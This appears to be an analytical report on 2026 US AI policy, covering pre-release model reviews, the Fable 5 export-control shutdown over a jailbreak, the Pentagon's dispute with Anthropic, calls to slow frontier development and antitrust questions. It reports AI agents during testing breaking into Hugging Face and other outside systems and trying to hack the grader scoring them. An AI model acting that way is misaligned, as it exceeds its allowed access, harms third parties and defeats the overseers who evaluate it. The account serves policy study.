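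The AI build-out's increasing dependence on borrowed money creates a different danger. The four largest spenders had $62 billion of operating cash left after capital spending in the latest 12 months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. The Bank of England estimates that the big cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

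The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) credits AI investment with supporting global growth but describes its financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both an investment and a customer. The Bank warns that such connections make trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread.

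The debt is a reason to slow down early, before companies borrow more. It also makes a government less likely to do so, because a new restriction might start the crisis that the Bank fears, and the president would get the blame. As the industry borrows more, the case for slowing it may grow stronger while governments become less likely to act.

### What the industry's influence explains

AI companies and their investors have many ways to make this case to the president. Trump made Sacks his AI czar and chose Michael Kratsios, a former Scale AI executive, as his science adviser. He launched the Action Plan at a summit whose hosts included the *All-In* podcast, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. Sacks is one of the podcast's presenters.

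The industry has also given money. Musk spent more than $250 million supporting Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election. Amazon, Google, Meta and Altman each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration. In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political group.

Some executives can reach the president directly. Trump made his "hoax" remark on 14 September 2026 during a live five-minute phone call with Nvidia's Huang, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles.

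These facts show that the industry has access, but not that Trump would have acted differently without it. Presidents appoint people who already share their views, and donors support candidates who already share theirs. In September, Trump refused to back a slowdown even though Musk and Altman both supported one, which is some evidence that donations do not simply buy policy. But public statements do not show how hard anyone pressed in private, and money may be more useful for blocking regulation than for obtaining it.

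Businesses can also influence a government without lobbying. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that elected leaders look after business because they need companies to invest and hire. On this view, Trump would protect the AI build-out even if no executive lobbied him, and a successor who disliked the industry would feel some of the same pressure.

To separate the effect of lobbying from this general pressure, we would need evidence that the president changed a decision because of what an executive told him. The calls before he withdrew an AI order in May 2026 are stronger evidence of this than any donation, but we can't conclude from their timing alone that they changed his mind.

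## What happened when US security officials asked for controls on new models?

The order that Trump withdrew in May 2026 was prompted by fears about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access* reports that the model alarmed intelligence agencies and cybersecurity companies, and that the administration soon changed its tone on AI safety. Anthropic shared Mythos only with selected partners, but this could not contain the problem for long, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos within weeks.

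By early May the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. One option was a government review before release. Some officials preferred a system that would let the government see each model first but not block it. The White House's cyber office was also working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

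### The order that Trump withdrew

Most of the draft order dealt with the government's own defences against hackers who use AI. In the disputed part, Trump would have asked developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 90 days before release, though they could decline. The aim was for defenders to find and fix software flaws before attackers found them.

Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* how the plan collapsed. On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. Officials called it off about three hours before it was due to begin, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

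Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had played a large role in AI policy since Mythos appeared, reportedly wanted Trump to sign. A few days earlier, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement had gone further, asking the president to require testing of advanced models.

David Sacks took the other side and telephoned Trump on the morning of the ceremony. He reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead. Trump then told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to do anything to "get in the way of" America's lead. One source explained his position more simply, saying he "just hates regulation".

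Both camps could claim to be defending national security, because Bessent's side feared that attackers might misuse a new model and Sacks's side feared that China might take advantage of extra time.

The length of the review mattered to the government as well as to industry. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed to a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that rate, a 90-day review would leave officials examining about six models at once, which CAISI might have struggled to do. A 30-day review would leave them with about two, and the 14 days that some industry officials wanted, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), with about one.

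The government stayed involved after the order was withdrawn. Tech Policy Press noted that CAISI was reportedly already forming a task force with other agencies to run classified evaluations, which didn't require the president's signature. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought this was the worst of both worlds, because officials would still get access to models but would agree on the terms privately, case by case.

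### The order of 2 June, clause by clause

Trump signed a very similar order 12 days later. BGR found two notable differences in the part on frontier models. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary gained a consulting role.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with securing the shorter period and keeping the scheme voluntary, although some people had pushed to make it compulsory. He and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, also pushed for the clause denying any licensing power. That clause was already in the leaked May draft, so Sacks's main gain between the two texts was the 60 days.

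The text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has five sections. In the first, Trump praised his administration for refusing to stifle innovation, then accepted that advanced AI creates new security problems. The second and third contain most of the agencies' tasks.

| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Committee on National Security Systems | Strengthen the defences of military and intelligence computers | 30 days |
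| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Issue binding instructions to civilian agencies, and help rural hospitals, small banks and utilities obtain defensive tools | 30 days |
| Treasury, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | Set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate the search for software flaws and their repair | 30 days |
| Office of Management and Budget | Look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | 30 days |
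| Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | 60 days |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA, consulting the White House and Commerce | Create the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework | 60 days |

The government had few specialists to do this work. The Tech Force, a programme launched in December 2025 to recruit them, had taken on only ten people by late May, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*.

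Section 3(a) of the order provides for a classified benchmark of hacking skill and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides which models qualify. Because the benchmark measures only cyber skills, a model that could help somebody make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The order also does not mention CAISI by name, although that centre had been testing models for biological and chemical dangers as well. About a week later, Gizmodo reported a White House directive that curbed CAISI's work.

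Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), a developer may ask whether a forthcoming model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early. The government must protect the company's secrets in return.

The 30-day period runs until the developer gives the model to the trusted partners, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out, though many news reports described it as a wait before public release. Trump did not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners could have the model to themselves, so the public might wait much longer than a month or never get the model at all. One law firm advised companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves to become partners.

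Clause (c) prevents officials from using section 3 to create a compulsory licence for new models, but section 5 preserves any powers they already have under other laws. The clause is therefore narrower than Defense One's description of it as forbidding agencies to impose licences. Under section 5, the order also creates no right to sue the government. In section 4, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

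AI safety advocates welcomed the order despite its weakness. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, told NOTUS that the order was an immense change from the previous year, when the White House had rejected AI safety as a concern.

### Eighteen days in June

A week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, who could use it to defend computer systems.

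Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Bessent about the finding, and the government acted within about a day. On Friday 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person.

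Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its rules on "deemed exports", under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The restriction therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers abroad. The company received the letter at 5:21 p.m. It had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

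The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak that helped users find software flaws. It replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could find. It argued that no company could release a frontier model if officials recalled every model with a comparable weakness.

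Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it later tested the finding against other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models identified the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot. If that is right, keeping foreigners away from Fable did little to deny them this particular ability. Rasser noted in late July that it was still unclear what the technical details were and whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's claims.

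Anthropic complied but disputed the decision. It worked with officials on an extra filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. It reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

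The company also went beyond the June order by offering the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and computing power for government research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began writing a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The scale is based on how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Such a scale would have helped in June, when the company and the government had no agreed standard for deciding whether a weakness justified a shutdown.

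Rasser thinks the legal basis was weak. According to a *Harvard Law Review* analysis he cites, the software never leaves the country when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's legal powers.

Seventeen days before the shutdown, Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise an excessive response to a frightening discovery. By 12 June Trump had signed an order to create such a process, but its framework was still seven weeks from completion.

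The shutdown interrupted sales rather than development, and 18 days is far short of a substantial slowdown. A longer shutdown might eventually have slowed the work of Anthropic's foreign researchers, who could not legally use the company's best model while the controls lasted.

### A request to OpenAI and a breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI also restricted its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, though without a legal order. In late June it limited the first release to a small number of trusted partners, whom officials approved one at a time, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. It released the model publicly on 9 July. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the same outlet that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides a model is a security risk. OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose two products on a Friday evening,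 which would have given it good reason to agree.

In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Anthropic later confirmed that its own models had broken into outside systems three times (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). 高 adds that the intrusions happened during tests and that the AI agents acted on their own.

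These incidents revealed a gap in the policy, because a government review in the last month before release cannot prevent a model from escaping its limits during the developer's earlier tests. The Trump administration still responded mainly by continuing with the framework it had ordered in June. At a meeting on 4 August, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions.

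The framework also did not create a process for companies to report such incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but Congress has passed no equivalent law. Axios also found that existing state laws, including California's 15-day reporting rule for critical safety incidents, did not cover what happened at Hugging Face.

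### A framework that only some companies have read

The White House said it finished the framework by its deadline at the beginning of August. It then showed the document to representatives of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia but did not let them copy or photograph it. Developers that were not invited had to rely on leaks.

People who attended described the main points to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national-security risk, but it does not clearly define either term. In one source's later summary, the official position is that companies know when they are making a new frontier model. During the review, the model must stay in a highly secure environment, with limits on which employees may use it and detailed records of who does. Officials from several agencies take part, and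 no single office is in charge.

The framework exempts open-weight models. This is awkward for a security policy, because a developer cannot withdraw such a model after release the way Anthropic withdrew Fable. But the exemption protects an industry that Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft support, and a voluntary American scheme could not stop Chinese developers from publishing their weights. Officials told companies that they might later extend the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

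Critics with very different views of regulation objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the White House was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than Biden's policy. Fortune (2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, compared the framework to a rulebook that does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it used. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right also called for the framework to be published.

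Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the process knew whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, more than a month after its completion, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The administration also considered handing some of the work to the industry. Officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation to oversee companies making the most advanced models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Such an organisation is a private body that writes and enforces rules for the companies that fund it. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises stockbrokers and is itself overseen by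 a federal agency.

A similar body for AI could hire experts at industry salaries and change its rules quickly, though the largest companies might write rules to suit themselves. Federal law requires most brokers to join the stockbrokers' regulator, but an executive order alone could not force an AI company to join the new body. Google has separately proposed an independent, industry-backed body under federal supervision to check voluntary safety audits. The outside auditors that the White House announced in December are a looser version of the same idea.

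### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The Pentagon had used a security power against Anthropic before the alarm over Mythos. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

On 27 February Trump told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. This designation lets the government exclude a company whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that Hegseth also ordered military contractors to end all business with the company. He gave Anthropic six months to hand its work to another supplier.

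The government still wanted the company's models. By spring the White House was working on guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use the company's new models, and Amodei was meeting officials in the West Wing.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August, ruling that it violated the company's constitutional rights. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote. She thought that officials who truly feared sabotage would not have kept trying to work with the company.

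In April a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued, saying it did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the defense secretary's job, and one judge dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

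The Pentagon has kept Anthropic on its blacklist despite Lin's ruling. A week after the ruling, Pentagon official Emil Michael announced that the company was still designated a supply chain risk, the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

In this February dispute, the government punished a company for limiting what the military could do with a model, whereas in the June shutdown it wanted stronger safeguards on one. Security officials do not always favour more restrictions on AI, and their priority in both cases was control over how people use it.

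### Does the word "security" explain the pattern?

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out a theory of securitisation. Governments normally handle issues through laws, budgets and open debate, if at all. But a leader may present an issue as a threat to the survival of the state, or of something else that people value. If the audience accepts this, officials can take emergency measures that would otherwise be unacceptable, such as acting in secret or setting aside normal procedures.

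Securitisation requires the audience's acceptance, so a leader who raises the alarm but persuades nobody has only attempted it. The theory applies whether the threat is real or imaginary.

The theory predicts that security concerns will move decisions about AI away from public rules and towards executive discretion. The table compares this prediction with the main episodes.

| Episode in 2026 | Legal power | What the public could read | Could the company refuse? |
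|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon designation, February and March | Two procurement statutes | The statutes and, later, court rulings | No, but it could sue |
| Order of 2 June | The president's authority over his own officials | The order, but not the benchmark | Yes |
| Shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Export-control law | The law, Anthropic's account and a leaked letter | No |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June | A request | Press reports | Formally yes |
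| August framework | None beyond the June order | Leaks | Formally yes |

The June shutdown fits best. Officials named a threat, gave few details and used a law in a way that had no known precedent, and the company obeyed within hours. The GPT-5.6 episode may be an even purer case, because officials decided who could use a commercial product without invoking any law.

The theory fits badly in one respect, because there were few public federal rules for security concerns to displace. Trump had already revoked Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers. Security concerns therefore mostly led to executive discretion where there had been no federal control. The state laws in California and New York remained in place.

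The events of May are also hard for the theory to explain. Bessent's camp and Sacks's camp both warned of threats to national security, and the theory does not predict which warning will prevail. Its emphasis on the audience helps somewhat. Trump was the audience who had to accept the warning, and on 21 May he found the danger from China more convincing than the danger from hackers. Twelve days later he accepted a smaller remedy for the threat from hackers.

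Just Security suggests a rival explanation, that Trump governs this way whether or not security is at stake. On this view, he prefers deals with powerful insiders to formal rule-making, and he controls access to money, goods or information to reward allies and punish enemies. One of its examples, which did not depend on a foreign threat, is an agreement his administration offered to universities that would give them better access to federal money in return for new obligations.

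This account explains Trump's methods better than securitisation does, but the word "security" helps explain why he could use them. Most of the powers in the table exist only because Congress wrote security laws in broad terms, and the appeals court in Washington gave the Pentagon more freedom because of a war. Lin's ruling shows that not every judge accepts a security justification.

### The case for flexible powers and the case against secret rules

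A government that discovers a dangerous model may have only hours to act, while a regulation usually takes months to write and a law can take years to pass. The Pentagon's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, also cited urgency in court in May, saying that the department had chosen its harshest measure because it needed to move quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that distrusted a supplier could stop buying from it, and that Congress required agencies to consider less intrusive measures first. Urgency is a better argument for stopping the release of a dangerous model than for blacklisting a company over contract terms.

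There are also good reasons to keep a benchmark secret. Developers could tune their models to do well or badly on published questions, and attackers could learn which abilities worried the NSA most. Companies will share more about an unreleased model if they trust the government to protect their secrets. Flexible standards are also easier to update. Biden's computing threshold was simple and public, but it was a weak indicator of what a particular model could do.

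Secrecy causes problems even for officials who want the system to work. Semafor reports that people in the industry worry that companies left out of the briefings may not join the voluntary reviews because they don't know enough about them. Businesses may also hesitate to adopt a model that could suddenly become unavailable. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that the country cannot regulate such an important technology with rules that are both secret and voluntary.

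The most serious objection is that nobody outside the government can tell a sound decision from a favour or a grudge. The June shutdown began with one large technology company's report about another's product, and it came three months after the Pentagon had blacklisted the product's maker. Michael had publicly called Amodei "a liar". Rasser does not claim that the shutdown was retaliation. He argues that even if its evidence was good, the government should have had a trusted way to check it and a milder remedy than a worldwide shutdown.

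Anthropic similarly supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, provided that Congress creates a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Its support is partly self-interested, because an established company can afford to comply more easily than a start-up can. But the power would also bind Anthropic, which has already experienced government action without such a process.

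The reasons for secrecy apply only to the benchmark's questions and the details of a newly discovered weakness. The White House could, without helping hackers, publish who makes the decision, what kind of evidence is enough, how long a suspension can last and how a company can appeal. It would then have to follow its own procedure when it wanted to make an exception.

Rasser proposes that Congress create an AI security agency with emergency powers and protection from both industry capture and political pressure. *Trump v. Slaughter* makes protection from political pressure hard to provide, but Congress could still require the agency's leaders to give written reasons, limit how long emergency orders last and let companies challenge them in court.

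## Why did the AI companies' call for a slowdown not win government support?

The fights over reviews and shutdowns were about models that companies had already built. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies raised the broader question of how fast anyone should build new ones, and several of them wanted to slow down. Trump rejected the idea within days, which suggests that the industry's resistance had not been the main obstacle to a slowdown.

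### What Amodei proposed

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies had to slow how fast they improved their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that scored their performance.

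Amodei accepted that the break-in had hurt nobody and cost little. But he worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by the end of September, Anthropic's count of similar intrusions by its own models had risen to four and Meta had disclosed a testing incident.

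People in the industry had been asking for help since early summer. In June Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In late July Fortune (2026) reported on a letter about slowing AI, which called for tools built with international coordination. Amodei went further in September by treating a slowdown as necessary, and he set out three steps:

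- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each frontier company with the access of an employee. They would check whether it kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress". Amodei expected some of this to need legal support from governments.
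- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it, not to stop training models. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. A delay of that length would be a substantial slowdown, although the first step alone would cause almost no delay.

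### Who agreed, and to what

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Murphy (2026) reported that afternoon, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, that Altman and Musk were among the first. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement.

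Endorsing a slower pace is easy, but the companies' firmest promises were about inspection. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that OpenAI joined Anthropic in committing to embedded evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops. A few days before the essay, OpenAI had also called for compulsory national safety requirements. A slowdown still required someone to decide which companies must slow down, by how much, and who would check, and Amodei wanted governments to help with this.

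### Trump's and Huang's replies

Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, but an agreement among companies in democracies would not bind Chinese ones. This is a weakness in his plan, because the extra year or two he wanted is longer than most estimates of that lead. The United States could take that time and stay ahead only if China joined in or something else slowed Chinese developers as well.

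However, Trump's slogan, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", doesn't address Amodei's fear, because a swarm of American AI agents that took over the internet would harm Americans even if the United States were far ahead in AI.

Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax can be partly checked. Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself, contained it and told law enforcement before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, so OpenAI did not make the attack up. Nobody can yet check the forecast of a much worse attack, because the period Amodei gave runs from March to September 2027.

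Trump wrote on Truth Social that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June showed that a president can act quickly against a product he knows about. But OpenAI took days to realise that its own models were attacking another company, and a president would have found out even later.

Huang also thinks the risks are overblown, and the Hugging Face incident supports him so far because it did little harm. The speed of change is evidence against him. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, has found that the length of software tasks models can complete on their own doubles about every four months, which amounts to an eightfold increase in a year. Models that can complete longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous, but a harmless incident in July is weak evidence of what a model could do the following July.

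Huang has a commercial interest in the race, but he does not dismiss safety altogether. Two weeks after disputing Amodei's fears, he signed an agreement with the White House that listed cyber, biological and chemical risks.

### Regulatory capture and product liability

Sacks questioned the companies' motives, writing that Amodei's call smacked of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it covers rather than the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* gives the example of drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no cheap generic could get through it.

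This argument has some merit. Anthropic, which hopes for a stock-market value above $2 trillion, could afford the safety tests it supports more easily than a newcomer could, and restrictions on open-weight models would hurt its cheapest rivals.

But the charge that AI companies want regulation to protect their early advantage fits tests and licences better than it fits a slowdown. A limit on how fast the best models improve mostly restrains the leading companies and gives the others a chance to catch up, which a company protecting its lead would not normally want. The leaders might still profit from slowing together as a cartel, because they could spend less on training and earn money from each model for longer. The government could guard against this by setting the limit itself instead of letting them negotiate one.

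Trump's argument also contradicts Sacks's. Trump said that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it, while Sacks thought it would entrench them.

Sacks added that the companies were acting partly out of self-interest, since they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a seriously damaging cyberattack. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product. Sacks is probably right about the self-interest. But executives who worry about paying for a catastrophe must think one is possible, so this motive is hard to reconcile with a hoax.

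Liability gives companies some reason to be careful without new regulation, as Sacks suggests, but victims would have to convince a court that the model was a defective product and that its maker, as well as the criminal who used it, should pay. They also could not collect more than the company owned. Any damage beyond that would fall on other people, so a developer has less reason to prevent the worst disasters than the public would like.

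### Can one company slow down alone?

"Stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," Sacks told the companies. He is right that a company needs no permission to slow down by itself. No law obliges Anthropic to train a larger model, and in April it had chosen not to release Mythos Preview to the public.

A company that slowed down alone might not make anyone safer, however. If one of four equal companies stopped for six months, the other three would go on improving the best models almost as fast as before. The company that stopped would lose customers and some of its influence over how careful the others were. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes this as a collective action problem, which resembles the prisoner's dilemma between two racing states. He adds that each company may think it is more careful than its rivals and conclude that it should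 keep going.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all AI developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. According to Fortune, the companies now want neutral, government-backed guidance that would hold them all to the same rules at the same time and verify that a slowdown was happening.

### The antitrust problem

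AI companies that agree among themselves to slow down may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust law that prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, or *per se*, without considering the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause could look like one because competitors would be promising not to develop or sell products.

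A safety justification might not protect the companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

Much depends on the design of the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities would stop work on it and notify other developers, who would pause similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. The table uses his analysis to compare several ways of arranging such a pause.

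| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Would it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low | Probably not, because rivals can carry on |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Moderate, because one company's failed test can still hold back another | Perhaps |
| The companies sign a formal agreement | High | More likely, if they can verify it and punish cheating |
| Congress requires it | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Most likely within the United States |

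Firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating would make a private pause work, but they would also help to prove an illegal agreement, because they all leave evidence of what the companies promised one another.

The lawsuits began almost immediately. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the slowdown.

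*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs had no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public support as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. They do not claim that the safety fears are fake. The companies can reply that praising an idea in public is not the same as agreeing to carry it out, but they might need years in court to establish that.

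The government could have reduced the antitrust risk, and AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about an exemption. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports. But companies could consistently make both requests. They would not need to agree on limits if the government set them, but they would need legal protection to do so if it refused.

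Opposition to an antitrust exemption extends well beyond the administration. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, although they want safety talks to go ahead under a different structure. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts almost unanimously opposed a special exemption from Congress. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Many of the experts would welcome official guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. Antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

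Guidance would help most with sharing research and agreeing on tests. It would do less for a joint slowdown, because a letter from the Justice Department would not stop consumers or state attorneys general from suing. The administration refused both to set a limit and to let the companies set one, so they were free to slow down only separately, the arrangement least likely to last.

### The White House Accord

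Trump instead offered the companies the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and six executives signed on 29 September. The executives were Amodei, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI. Microsoft did not sign.

The accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models. Each should have four layers of control and audit:

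1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

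Large companies and banks manage financial risk in much the same way. The third layer resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators, although an auditor who visits once a year would see much less than one who works inside the company. The White House's December announcement about outside auditors set a deadline for this layer.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The table compares the accord and Trump's other responses with what Amodei asked for.

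| Amodei's proposal | The White House's response |
|---|---|
| Governments require embedded evaluators | Companies promise outside audits |
| Companies agree on safety standards | Companies promise to meet regularly and develop them |
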